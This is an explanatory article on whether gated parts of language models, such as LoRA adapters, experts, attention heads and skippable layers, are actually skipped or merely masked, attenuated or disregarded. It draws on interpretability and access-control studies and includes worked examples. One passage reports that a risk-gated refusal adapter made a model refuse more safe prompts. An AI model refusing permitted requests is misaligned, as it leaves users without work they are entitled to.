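# Whether conditionally gated components in language models are skipped or merely ignored

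## What it means for part of a model to be switched off

A conditionally gated component is a part of a neural network that should contribute only when some condition holds. In a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, the component may be a small add-on for one customer, one of several parallel sub-networks, or a whole layer. The condition may be a user's permission or a score that the model computes from the text. When the condition fails, people say the component is off. The computer may skip the component's arithmetic, or it may do all of it and then discard the result, shrink it, or produce an answer that happens not to reflect it.

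Suppose a hospital runs one model for all its staff, with an add-on trained on patient records. A receptionist isn't authorized to see those records, so the service switches off the add-on for her requests. The answers she receives contain no names or diagnoses, but the operator can't tell from them whether the add-on ran without effect or never ran, because both can produce the same text.

Several research systems work roughly this way. Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, train several add-ons for one model, one that reveals private details and others that redact or blur them. A secret key at the start of the request selects one add-on, and a request with a missing or wrong key goes to a privacy-preserving one. In their tests the selecting module picked the right add-on every time, but this doesn't show whether the revealing add-on, when not selected,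 still did some computation before the software discarded its result. That depends on the serving code. *SEQR* (2025) describes an older design, AdapterSwap, which splits training data among separate add-ons and applies only those that a given user is allowed to use. A system can also close access by adding a component, as in *Locket* (2025), where the service locks a feature by attaching an add-on trained to refuse it.

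### The computation around a gate

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. A forward pass is one run of the model, which takes the input tokens and computes a score for every possible next token. The software uses those scores to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Between the input and the scores lies a stack of layers, and each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. The feed-forward block transforms each token's vector on its own. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the two steps as

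x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

and leave out a rescaling step that keeps training stable. The running vector x is the residual stream. Every block adds its result to the stream, so a block that adds the zero vector leaves the stream exactly as if the block did not exist.

A component can have effects through attention after it has stopped running. For each token, the block computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, turns the matches into weights, and uses those weights to sum the values. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so serving software stores them in a key-value cache. With this cache, the model needs to process little more than the newest token at each step, as *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with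 Activated LoRA* (2025) explains.

An adapter is a small trained addition to a model whose original parameters (the numbers that training sets) stay fixed. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced what is now the common kind, low-rank adaptation. Where the original model multiplies an input x by a weight matrix W, LoRA adds a second path, which multiplies x by a thin matrix A and the result by another thin matrix B:

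h = Wx + BAx

The adapter is small because A and B are thin. In GPT-3, whose vectors have 12,288 entries, a square weight matrix holds about 151 million numbers. Hu and colleagues found that A and B can be as thin as one or two rows or columns, and at two they hold 49,152 numbers together. Engineers often attach LoRA to the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, and the adapter then also changes what goes into the cache.

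In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) built language models in which one layer holds many feed-forward networks, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, and under top-k routing the layer uses only the k with the highest scores. The layer's output is the sum of G(x)_i · E_i(x) over all experts, where E_i(x) is the output of expert i and G(x)_i is the weight the router gives it, which is zero for every expert outside the top k. Some of their models had 4,096 experts and used four per input. "Wherever G(x)_i = 0, we need not compute E_i(x)," they write. The formula allows a program to skip those experts but doesn't require it to. A program that computed all 4,096 experts and multiplied 4,092 of the results by zero would also satisfy the formula, but it would do far more computation.

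### Five states

Each of these designs has a gate, which is a number or decision that sets whether, and how strongly, the component contributes. A soft gate scales the contribution continuously, while a hard gate is either open or closed. A component that looks switched off from outside can be in any of five states.

- Disregarded: the component runs and changes the model's internal vectors, but the answer does not show it.
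- Attenuated: the component runs, and the gate scales its result down to a small non-zero amount.
- Masked: the component runs, and the software removes its result exactly, by multiplying it by zero or by selecting another value in its place.
- Skipped: the computer carries out no operation that uses the component's parameters for this token or request.
- Absent: the component's parameters are not in memory, so the computer cannot execute them.

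"Ignored" covers disregarded, attenuated and masked components, which all run but have little or no visible effect. "Skipped" always needs a scope, because an expert that is idle for one token may well run for the next.

### One layer worked by hand

A layer small enough for mental arithmetic shows how the states differ. It has the LoRA form, with a gate g in front of the adapter:

y = Wx + g·BAx

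Let x = (1, 2), and let W be the identity matrix, so Wx = x. Let A be the row (1, −1) and B the column (2, 0). The adapter's path computes Ax = 1·1 + (−1)·2 = −1, then multiplies B by −1, which gives BAx = (−2, 0). With the gate fully open, at g = 1, the layer's output is y = (1, 2) + (−2, 0) = (−1, 2). At g = 0.05 it is (0.9, 2), and at g = 0 it is (1, 2).

If the final readout, the step that turns the internal vector into an answer, uses only the second coordinate, the answer is 2 at every gate setting. This is disregard, because the answer stays the same even at g = 1, where the adapter runs at full strength and moves the first coordinate from 1 to −1. A readout that uses both coordinates can also produce disregard. If the two coordinates were scores for two candidate tokens and the software always chose the higher one, it would choose the second token at all three gate settings.

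| State | Gate | Multiplications that use A or B | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disregarded | 1 | 4 | (−1, 2) | 2 |
| Attenuated | 0.05 | 4 | (0.9, 2) | 2 |
| Masked | 0 | 4 | (1, 2) | 2 |
| Skipped | 0 | 0 | (1, 2) | 2 |
| Absent | none | 0 | (1, 2) | 2 |

The masked and skipped rows come from two programs for the same formula. The masked program computes Ax and BAx, multiplies the result by zero and adds it to Wx. The skipped program checks g first and returns Wx without computing either product. Someone who sees only the model's answer cannot tell any of the five states apart. Access to y is enough to identify the disregarded and attenuated adapters, but not to distinguish masked, skipped and absent ones from each other.

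A small gate can still have a large effect. If B were (200, 0), the adapter's result would be (−200, 0), and the same g = 0.05 would give y = (−9, 2).

A missing adapter file is also weak evidence that the adapter is absent. Hu and colleagues point out that an operator can add BA to W before serving and store only the sum, which removes the extra computation. In the toy layer, the merged matrix has the rows (3, −2) and (0, 1), and it turns (1, 2) into (−1, 2), exactly as the open adapter does. The adapter is fully in effect, although A and B are no longer held separately in memory. It also no longer has a gate, so to switch it off the operator has to subtract BA from the merged weights or load the original matrix.

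### Two properties that people confuse

Two properties underlie the five states. The first is that the output does not depend on the component's parameters, so changing the values in A and B would not change the output. The second is that no operation uses those parameters.

The second property implies the first for that computation, because numbers that no operation reads cannot change its result. The converse is false, as the masked adapter shows. When g = 0, y = (1, 2) for any finite A and B, but the program still performs four multiplications with them.

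Independence also requires more than that removing the adapter leaves the answer unchanged. With the readout on the second coordinate, removing the open adapter changes nothing, but replacing B = (2, 0) with (2, 1) lowers the answer from 2 to 1. The adapter had no effect only because of the particular values it held. Every new LoRA adapter is a similar example. Hu and colleagues start B at zero, so before training the adapter runs and adds exactly zero. Its output is still sensitive to B, which allows training to start.

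The words "for that computation" matter because of the key-value cache. Suppose the toy layer produces vectors for the cache, and an earlier token with x = (1, 2) passed through it at g = 1, so the cache holds (−1, 2). The service then closes the gate and skips the adapter for the next token. No operation for that token uses A or B, but the adapter still affects it, because its attention step uses the cached (−1, 2), where a model without the adapter would have stored (1, 2).

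According to *Activated LoRA* (2025), the base model cannot reuse cache entries from tokens after the adapter was turned on. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) swaps the stored keys and values of earlier tokens between a base model and its LoRA version, with everything else held fixed, to trace where trained behaviour arises. A claim that a component did not run must specify which stretch of text it covers.

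### Who needs the distinction

An engineer who wants to save computation needs a component to be skipped, because a masked component takes about as much computation as an active one. Even small components can add noticeable time. Hu and colleagues timed GPT-2 medium on single short inputs and found that an older style of adapter, which inserts extra layers, lengthened a forward pass from 19.8 milliseconds to 23.9 or 25.8, depending on the adapter's design.

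*Conditional Adapters* (Lei, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reverses the usual arrangement. The adapter runs on every token, and the large pretrained layer is the gated component, processing only the tokens that a router selects. The paper reports speeds two to eight times those of ordinary adapters, with moderate to no loss of accuracy. This gain depends on gathering the selected tokens before the expensive layer starts. In the default version, the layer is only partly skipped for the remaining tokens. They never enter the feed-forward block, but they still supply keys and values to the attention block, so some of the layer's parameters are still applied to them.

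Operators who restrict access are in a different position. If the hospital cares only that nothing from the records reaches the receptionist, exact masking is enough, as long as the mask is always right and no old cache entries leak in. If it has promised that the restricted parameters take no part in her requests, it needs evidence that they are skipped. Such evidence is not yet routine for services with many adapters. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) ties the adapter its owner approved to the one that runs inside a hardware-isolated machine, but only for one fixed adapter. It leaves services that choose an adapter for each request to future work. Huang and Singh (2026), in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, address the operator's question directly and report that a LoRA adapter was called even when its access decision was "deny".

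Interpretability researchers have the same problem when a component seems to contribute nothing. As Zhang and colleagues explain, the additive residual stream lets them split a prediction into the contributions of individual components. A contribution of zero can come from a masked component or a skipped one. If the router skipped an expert, the zero shows only that the router didn't choose it, and what the expert would have computed remains unknown. If the expert ran and the software masked its result, a researcher could have recorded that result before the masking. A disregarded component's contribution, by contrast, stays in the residual stream, where a later layer or a different question about the same text may bring it out.

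## Models that compute something and leave it out of the answer

A program can skip an adapter or an expert because each is a separate component. A dense transformer, a language model without routed experts or other hard gates, has no separate component for each behaviour. It performs the same operations on each token as it would for any other text, even when the prompt forbids a topic, training has taught the model to refuse a request, or a rule contains an "else" that does not apply.

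### Why a dense model executes everything

At every layer, the program applies all the attention and feed-forward matrices to each token's vector. Multiplying a vector of d entries by a d × d matrix takes d² multiplications, whatever the entries are. The prompt determines the entries, but the program has no step that skips a matrix based on their values. An instruction such as "do not mention knives" adds a few more tokens. It changes the vectors of later tokens through attention, but the list of operations for each of them stays the same.

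A dense language model applies every weight matrix in each forward pass, though some work can be saved. The table that turns tokens into their first vectors is a lookup, so the program reads only the rows for tokens that occur. Some feed-forward blocks produce many exact zeros, which special software can use to save work. A ten-word refusal also needs fewer forward passes than a full page. In a mixture-of-experts model, each pass still applies all the parts that no router controls.

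A model doesn't necessarily work out the forbidden text every time it refuses. Its matrices may run and produce vectors that contain none of that text. The program's design determines whether the parameters are used, but researchers have to examine the activations (the internal vectors) to find out whether the model computed a particular piece of content.

### A rule with an "else"

*Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026) studied what happens inside a model that follows a rule such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". Each prompt gave the rule, eight worked examples and a new number, and the model completed it with one word. The study tested three open models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B, with the rule written in six languages.

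Under one fixed rule, the condition and the answer always go together, so an internal vector that predicts one also predicts the other. To separate the two, Thavarasa and Sukumar also used a swapped rule, "output cat, otherwise dog". They then used activation patching, copying the last token's vector at a single layer from one run into another, and checked whether the answer changed.

Take a receiving run with the standard rule and the number 7, where the model answers "dog". In Gemma-3-4B, with English prompts, copying had these typical effects:

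| Run that supplied the vector | Condition in that run | Answer in that run | Result of copying at layer 22 | Result of copying at layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rule, number 3 | false | cat | cat | cat |
| Swapped rule, number 7 | true | cat | dog | cat |
| Swapped rule, number 3 | false | dog | cat | dog |

Copying the vector at layer 22 transfers whether the condition is true or false, and the receiving run then applies its own rule to choose the word. By layer 23, the copied vector transfers the chosen word itself. Copying from a run with the swapped rule and the condition still true changed the answer in 0% of cases at layer 22 and in 99% at layer 23.

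The condition appears earlier, at the position of the number. Copying the vector there changed the answer in 83% of cases at layer 14 and 75% at layer 15. The effect was gone by layer 20, when the model had already moved the result to the last token. Thavarasa and Sukumar set a criterion in advance for a separate condition stage, and 17 of the 18 combinations of model and language met it. They attribute the exception to their rule for choosing which layer to test.

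They also looked for a separate mechanism that picks the word and didn't find one. A learned set of directions in the residual stream switched "dog" and "cat" almost perfectly, but switched a new pair, "fox" and "owl", in at most 1.3% of cases. When they patched attention heads, changing the number and changing the rule involved largely the same heads. In Qwen3-8B, the two lists of six heads were identical. These searches covered particular layers and small sets of directions, so they could have missed a more complicated mechanism. Still, the results show no sign of separate "dog" and "cat" parts with a gate that opens one of them.

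The experiment doesn't measure whether the model also prepares "cat" when it answers "dog". Overwriting the condition at layer 22 produces "cat", so the later layers can still retrieve that word. The model may have already prepared it, or the later layers may have retrieved it only after the overwrite, since attention can still read the rule in the prompt.

### Correct answers that the model does not give

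When a task has two correct answers, researchers can search more directly for the one the model doesn't give. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, built like GPT-3 Small, to find a path between two nodes of a graph, given a list of the graph's edges. Every example had two correct paths and one decoy, an incorrect path that shared no nodes with the correct ones. They then asked whether the vectors the model computed before writing its answer also contained information about the correct path it did not write.

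Their measure was mutual information,

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log [p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. It is zero if knowing X says nothing about Y, and it grows as X narrows down Y. Estimating it for thousands of raw vectors is impractical, so they trained a second network to compress all the vectors of a prompt into one code from a fixed list, and another to do the same for whole paths. Counting how often codes occurred together gave the probabilities. They divided the information about the unused correct path by the information about the decoy, using only examples that the model had solved.

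| Nodes in the path | Training objective | Ratio, unused path to decoy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | predict the next token | 7.60 | 0.92 |
| 4 | predict several tokens | 6.29 | 0.88 |
| 6 | predict the next token | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| 6 | predict several tokens | 1.82 | 0.85 |

All four ratios are above 1, so the vectors carried more information about the unused path than about the decoy. The difference is large for short paths and modest for long ones. But the ratios don't measure absolute amounts, so even a ratio of 7.60 could reflect very little information about the unused path. They also depend on how the second network compresses the vectors. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say that their method captures averages over a dataset and can't interpret an individual prompt.

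I think the larger gap is that nobody removed the information to see what would change.

A vector that describes the graph well could contain information about the second path even if no later layer uses that path as a candidate. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues point out that probes (classifiers trained to read information from a model's vectors) can detect features that the model does not use for its task.

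*From Brewing into Resolution* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how long an answer can be present in a model before the model can use it. The researchers gave models short Python programs with one-digit answers. At each layer, they tried to read the answer with a linear probe, and also by moving the layer's vector into a prompt without the code and letting the model's remaining layers finish. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, where both methods succeeded, the probe did so on average 10.7 layers earlier, about 38% of the model's depth. In between, the probe could read the answer, but the model's own later layers could not yet decode it under this test. The main analysis follows the correct answer through the layers, so it leaves open what happens to the branch that a program does not take.

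The models make some of their errors after computing the correct answer. The correct digit reaches a usable form, but later layers overwrite it with a wrong one. These are ordinary layers that always run, and no gate blocks the correct digit. On arithmetic programs, this happened in 25.4% of cases with two steps and 47.5% with four. When Chen and colleagues put the earlier vector back in at a later layer, they recovered the correct answer in 47.8% of such cases, averaged across tasks.

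### Telling a model not to think about something

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, an Anthropic study, Lindsey (2026) tested whether an instruction can change a model's internal vectors without changing its text. Lindsey asked Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In the comparison condition, Lindsey told them not to think about the word.

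To measure the effect, Lindsey computed the cosine similarity between a vector c associated with the word and the model's activation a at each token of the sentence. Cosine similarity, a·c / (|a||c|), is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The baseline was the activation's similarity to the vectors of unrelated words.

Similarity was higher under "think" than under "don't think" in all the models, and in most it was above the baseline even under "don't think". The gap typically appeared in the second half of the layers and shrank towards the end. In Claude Opus 4.1 the similarity fell back to the baseline by the final layer, while in the Claude 3 models it stayed above the baseline. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as directly instructing the model to think about it.

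This is close to disregarding a gated component, since the internal vectors change and the sentence does not. However, the answer leaves out a pattern of activations, not a component with its own parameters. The prompt also contains the word "aquariums" in both conditions, while the baseline uses different words, so the remaining similarity under "don't think" could come from the mention alone. Lindsey tried sentences that mention the word without giving an instruction, such as "I don't often think about aquariums", and found a much smaller gap or none between their positive and negative versions. This supports the claim that the gap depends on the instruction, but it doesn't explain the remaining similarity.

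*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), also from Anthropic, later repeated the experiment with another way of reading the vectors. Its "Jacobian lens" lists the words that an activation tends to make the model produce, now or later, on average over many contexts. When the prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" topped the list across a range of layers. In the last layers, the list switched to the next piece of the sentence. When the instruction was to evaluate 3² − 2, "nine" appeared first and "seven" appeared at later layers.

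Over many trials, the concept appeared on the list less often after "ignore X" than after "think about X", but more often than with no instruction, when it almost never appeared. Merely mentioning the concept could have almost as strong an effect as an instruction to focus on it, which makes the simpler explanation of Lindsey's leftover more plausible. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) extends the comparison to a model that also processes images. At layers 37–61, similarity to the concept was higher under "imagine" than under "do not think" for 95–99% of concepts. Both instructions name the concept, so the mention can't account for the difference.

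Experiments that tell open models not to mention a concept give similar results, with the same difficulty. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, used prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment. Do not mention white bear." Llama-3.1-8B never used the forbidden words when given the prohibition, but used them in 10% of its answers to prompts that left the concept out. A probe still detected the concept in the activations. Averaged over tokens at layer 1, its score was 0.792 with the prohibition, 0.761 with an instruction to include the concept, and 0.160 with neither.

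At layer 1, much of that probably comes from the words of the prompt. Ramnauth and Scassellati also forbade concepts by description, for example "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", and the score was still 0.664. But a description also conveys the concept to the model. The answers are better evidence that the concept has an effect. They were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than answers to prompts that left it out, by 0.012 on the study's similarity measure. Ramnauth and Scassellati describe their evidence as correlational, and can't say whether the lingering representation helps the model obey or merely accompanies obedience. They tested instructions in prompts, so the result may not carry over to refusals learned in training.

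*Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) connects a related effect to particular attention heads. A forbidden word can become more likely again after distracting text, and typically 15–20 heads account for at least 80% of this rebound. The study classes 43.7% of heads as neutral, meaning they neither raise nor lower the word's probability, but these heads also run on every token.

The operator of a gated system needs to know where decoded information came from as well as whether it is present. Suppose an engineer at the hospital closes the gate on the patient-records adapter and a probe still detects a patient's diagnosis at layer 20. The adapter may have run, but the base model may also have learned the diagnosis in its own training, or the receptionist may have typed it. Information from any of these sources can appear in the same residual stream. If the probe finds nothing, the adapter could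 still have run and produced something the probe wasn't trained to detect. To test whether the information came from the adapter, the engineer has to change the adapter or its gate and see whether the information changes.

### Attention heads that add almost nothing

Contributions from attention heads are easier to trace, because a researcher can record each head's output before it joins the residual stream. An attention block contains many heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. Some heads add almost nothing to the stream on many inputs, even though the computer runs them in full.

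This happens because the softmax function turns a head's match scores into positive weights that sum to 1, so the head cannot give zero weight to everything. But it can put most of the weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, usually the first token of the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Suppose the first token has the value (0.01, 0) and a later one has (2, 1). With weights of 0.96 and 0.04, the head's output is about (0.09, 0.04). With the weights reversed, it would be about (1.92, 0.96), but the program does the same multiplications in both cases.

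Work from 2024 introduced the terms "active" and "dormant" for these two conditions. The terms apply to a head on a particular input, since a head that is dormant on one kind of text may be active on another. A dormant head is attenuated in the sense used here, although it has no separate gate and its attention weights act as the gate instead.

Newer designs add the gate explicitly. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 30 variants of models with 1.7 and 15 billion parameters, trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The largest improvement came from multiplying the attention output by a sigmoid gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. The attention sink also disappeared. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) writes a version with one gate per head as

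g_h(x) = σ(x·W_h), gated output = g_h(x) · head_h(x),

where σ is the sigmoid function and W_h holds the gate's own parameters. The gate acts after the head has computed its attention weights, so a low value saves none of that work. A sigmoid also never reaches exactly zero, which makes this attenuation and not masking.

The sink and the gate are more closely related than they look. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that one kind of learned sink is mathematically the same as a gate. Let s_t be the score for token t, and let S be the sum of exp(s_t) over all tokens. The ordinary attention weight is exp(s_t)/S. Now add a learned score b that belongs to no token, so that the weight becomes

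exp(s_t)/(S + exp(b)) = [exp(s_t)/S] · [S/(S + exp(b))].

The last factor is the same for every token and equals σ(log S − b). If S = 1 and exp(b) = 19, it is 0.05, which shrinks the head's whole output to a twentieth of its size. When the scores are high compared with b, the factor is close to 1.

An explicit gate reduces a model's need for an attention sink. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that attention to the first token fell from 47% to 4% in its gated design, and that gate values averaged about 0.11. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) found that during training, attention became concentrated on the first token in models without gates, and much less so in models with them.

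These results change how researchers should look for dormant heads. In an ungated model, heavy attention to the first token is a useful sign of dormancy, but a gated head can spread its attention over the whole text and still add almost nothing because its gate is nearly closed. The average gate value is also a poor guide, because it leaves out the size of the vector the gate scales and can hide a gate that is nearly closed on one token and wide open on the next. Researchers need to measure the size of the gated output for the token in question and its effect on later layers.

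## How a gate reaches a small value or an exact zero

Unlike the sigmoid gates in those attention blocks, some gates output an exact zero on many tokens, which removes a component's result completely. In most gates, the model computes a score s from its internal vectors or from an instruction, and a gate function turns s into the number g that multiplies the component's result. The gate function determines the lowest value g can take.

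### Gate functions

In the table, clamp(s, 0, 1) equals s between 0 and 1 and stays at the nearer end outside that range.

| Gate | Formula | Exact zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) | no |
| ReLU | max(0, s) | yes, when s ≤ 0 |
| Clamped | clamp(s, 0, 1) | yes, when s ≤ 0 |
| Threshold | 1 if σ(s) > t, otherwise 0 | yes, at or below the threshold |
| Top-k | softmax over the k highest scores | yes, for every other component |
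| Outside decision | a = 0 or 1 | yes, when a = 0 |

A sigmoid gives 0.5 at s = 0, about 0.0067 at s = −5 and about 0.0003 at s = −8. On a computer, its output eventually becomes exactly zero because the number format can't represent positive values that small, but in common formats this takes a score of around −90.

Top-k selection produces exact zeros by replacing all but the k highest scores with −∞ before the softmax, since e^(−∞) = 0. If three experts have scores of 2, 1 and 0, an ordinary softmax gives them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while top-k selection with k = 2 gives them 0.73, 0.27 and 0. The third expert would be selected with the same score if either of the others scored below 0. The rule always selects k experts, however poorly they fit the token. To exclude a particular expert, an operator has to act before the selection, as Huang and Singh do with their private experts.

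An outside decision sets the gate without using the model's vectors. In the hospital example, the service looks up the receptionist's permissions and sets a = 0 for her whole request, and nothing she types can change a through the model. A designer can combine the two kinds of gate as a·σ(s), which lets the model adjust the adapter's strength for authorized users and gives an exact zero for everyone else. With any of these gates, whether a zero saves any computation depends on the software.

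### A small gate in 16-bit arithmetic

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a gate above zero can still produce the same output as a closed one. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 0.5 and 1, it can store only multiples of 1/256, about 0.0039 apart.

In the toy layer from the first section, y = Wx + g·BAx, with Wx = (1, 2) and BAx = (−2, 0). A sigmoid gate changes the first coordinate as follows:

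| Gate input s | g | First coordinate, exact | First coordinate, stored in bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.0067 | 0.9866 | 0.98828125 |
| −8 | 0.0003 | 0.9993 | 1 |
| none (gate closed) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At s = −5 the change remains after rounding, though slightly altered. At s = −8 the exact first coordinate is closer to 1 than to 255/256, the next lower representable number, so the computer stores 1. The second coordinate is 2 in every row. The stored output at s = −8 therefore matches a closed gate's output bit for bit, even though the program performed all four multiplications with A and B. The same happens in this layer for every gate input below about −6.9.

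The match depends on the numbers chosen. With B = (200, 0), the gate at s = −8 would subtract about 0.067, and the stored coordinate would be about 0.934. If the first coordinate of Wx were 0 instead of 1, rounding would also preserve the small change, because bfloat16 spaces its numbers much more finely near zero. A 32-bit format would store 0.9993 in the original example. Identical outputs on one input are weak evidence that a gate is exactly zero, because on another token the adapter result may be larger or the entries it changes may be smaller.

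### What "off" means in three gated adapters

Chung, Han and colleagues (2026), in *FiLoRA*, use a written instruction to set the gates. They add several groups of LoRA updates to models that process text, images or sound, and assign each group to a type of evidence, such as a film's plot or the look of its poster. For an instruction I, the weight matrix becomes

W' = W + Σ g_k(I) · ΔW_k,

where ΔW_k is the update of group k and g_k(I) is a sigmoid gate. The gates are the same in every layer and stay fixed while the model writes its answer.

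Chung and colleagues measured how far instructions move the gates by comparing instructions to focus on a type of evidence with instructions to ignore it. On a film-genre task, the gates for relevant evidence differed by 0.42 on average between the two instructions, and those for misleading evidence, such as poster colours, by 0.47. A gate that fell by 0.42 from 0.8 would still let through 38% of the update, so an instruction to ignore evidence weakens the update without removing it. This weakening applies only to the added updates, and the original model still processes the poster with its own weights.

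*CLEAR* (2026) describes an adapter that makes a model refuse harmful requests, with a gate that depends on estimated risk. The model first reads the prompt with the adapter disabled, and a small network turns vectors from three layers into a score g between 0 and 1. The model then computes

h' = (W + g·ΔW)h

in each adapted matrix, with the same g for the prompt and the whole answer. A harmless prompt should get a low score, but no cut-off turns a low score into zero.

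The training labels were 0 for safe prompts and 1 for unsafe ones, but the average scores ended up much closer together. Unsafe prompts averaged only 0.07 to 0.09 higher than safe ones in three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and 0.24 higher in the 7-billion-parameter model. The scores still ranked prompts well, and in the largest model an unsafe prompt outscored a safe one about 96% of the time. So a gate can reliably separate two groups of prompts without switching the adapter off for either.

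Some side effects on harmless tasks are consistent with this. With the gated adapter, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 4.8% of safe test prompts, up from 2.8%. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 75.1% to 73.5%, while with an adapter that was always fully on it was 66.7%. On a broad knowledge test, however, the gated model scored 63.6%, slightly below the always-on model's 64.2%. These results could come from an adapter that is slightly on for every prompt or from one that is strongly on for a few misjudged prompts.

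The Engram adapter of Hou and Wang (2026), in *When to Adapt*, combines a hard mask with a soft gate. It is meant to help a model in one domain, such as news, and to leave it alone elsewhere. During training, the adapter learns vectors for short sequences of two or three tokens and stores them in tables. For each token of a new text, it looks up the latest sequences at several table positions. If training never filled one of the positions for a sequence, the adapter multiplies all the vectors it found for that sequence by zero. It then combines the remaining vectors into one vector m and adds

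0.2 · g · m

to the model's hidden vector, where g is a sigmoid gate.

When no sequence matches, m is exactly zero, so the adapter adds nothing, whatever the value of g. According to the paper's formula, the gate is then half open, with g = σ(0) = 0.5, because the terms in its score are also zero. The reported averages imply a somewhat higher value, around 0.6.

Off-domain text still produces matches, because domains share phrases and different sequences can land on the same table positions. When Hou and Wang gave medical questions to an adapter trained on news, they measured:

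| Quantity | All tokens | Tokens with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 100% | 28.26% |
| Average gate value | 0.599 | 0.640 |
| Average size of the added vector, relative to the hidden vector | 0.078% | 0.275% |

The last row fits an exact zero on all other tokens, since 28.26% of 0.275% is 0.078%. A gate at 0.64 removes only about a third of the result, although Hou and Wang call the gate the primary defence against unwanted changes. They estimate that the gate shrinks the result by a factor of about 1.8. The result must be small mostly because of the fixed factor of 0.2 and because m itself is small.

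The small additions still changed the model's preferred answer on 7.55% of the medical questions. Accuracy fell only from 53.65% to 53.60% because almost as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Bfloat16 typically loses changes below about 0.2% to 0.4% of an entry. The average addition, 0.078%, is below that range, but the addition exceeded 1.1% on one in twenty matched tokens, so the average alone doesn't show whether rounding removes the additions. When this adapter is "off", its output is exactly zero on most off-domain tokens and reduced on the rest.

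### Training a gate that has to close

Training relies on gradients, which measure how the model's error changes when a parameter changes slightly. A threshold gate has no useful gradient. If its score rises from −1 to −0.9, the gate and the component's contribution both stay at zero, so the gradient is zero even if a score above the threshold would reduce the error. At the threshold, the gate's value jumps and the gradient is undefined.

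One solution is to train with a soft gate and harden it afterwards. Ghasemlou (2026), in *Dopamine*, gives each neuron of a small network a gate

g = σ(c·(z − τ)),

where z is the neuron's input, τ is a learned threshold and c sets how sharp the gate is. After training, the gate can become 1 if z > τ and 0 otherwise. For an input half a unit below the threshold, g is 0.38 at c = 1, 0.0067 at c = 10 and about 2 × 10^(−22) at c = 100. The sharpest version is almost a hard gate already, but its slope at that point has almost vanished too, and Ghasemlou names vanishing gradients as a problem for very sharp gates. The experiment used images of handwritten digits, not language. Training the thresholds alone left accuracy at 83.3%, the same as without any adaptation, and nearly all the improvement came from a separate scaling factor.

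Hardening a gate changes what later layers receive. In the toy layer, a gate of 0.27 gives a first coordinate of 1 − 0.54 = 0.46. A threshold of 0.5 sets that gate to zero, which makes the coordinate 1. Later layers trained on values like 0.46 then receive values they weren't trained on.

The straight-through estimator avoids this mismatch by using the hard gate to compute the output and the soft gate's slope to compute the gradient. Sikdar (2026), in *LayerRoute*, applies it to whole layers of a language model, with the formula

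ĝ = 1[σ(s) > 0.5] − stop(σ(s)) + σ(s).

The first term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the software treats a value inside "stop" as a constant when it computes gradients. The two sigmoids cancel, so ĝ is always 0 or 1. Only the last term contributes to the gradient, and its slope is σ(s)·(1 − σ(s)). At s = −1 the gate is exactly 0, but training uses a slope of about 0.2.

The gate then chooses between running a layer and passing its input on unchanged:

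x_next = ĝ·layer(x) + (1 − ĝ)·x.

The gradient for ĝ depends on the difference between layer(x) and x, even when ĝ = 0. The program therefore has to compute a closed layer during training if the prediction error is to influence whether that layer opens. The same layer can be masked during training and skipped once the model is deployed.

Sikdar trained such gates on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has 24 layers. The nine middle layers started with a score of about −1, which gives σ(−1) ≈ 0.27, and the others with about +1, which gives 0.73. After 3,000 training steps, the reported values were still about 0.27 and 0.73. The middle layers, which Sikdar describes as reliably closed, reach an exact zero only because their values are compared with a threshold of 0.5. Without that threshold, each would still contribute more than a quarter of its change to x.

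The reported values also don't fit the skipping that Sikdar measured. If nine of 24 layers were always closed, the model would skip 37.5% of its layers. But on 100 test examples, it skipped an average of 15.25% for requests that call a software tool and 2.34% for planning and reasoning tasks, so the middle layers must have been open on many inputs. The mismatch may arise because the values of 0.27 and 0.73 mostly reflect the starting settings rather than the scores on real inputs. Finding out which layers were closed requires the 0-or-1 decisions for each input.

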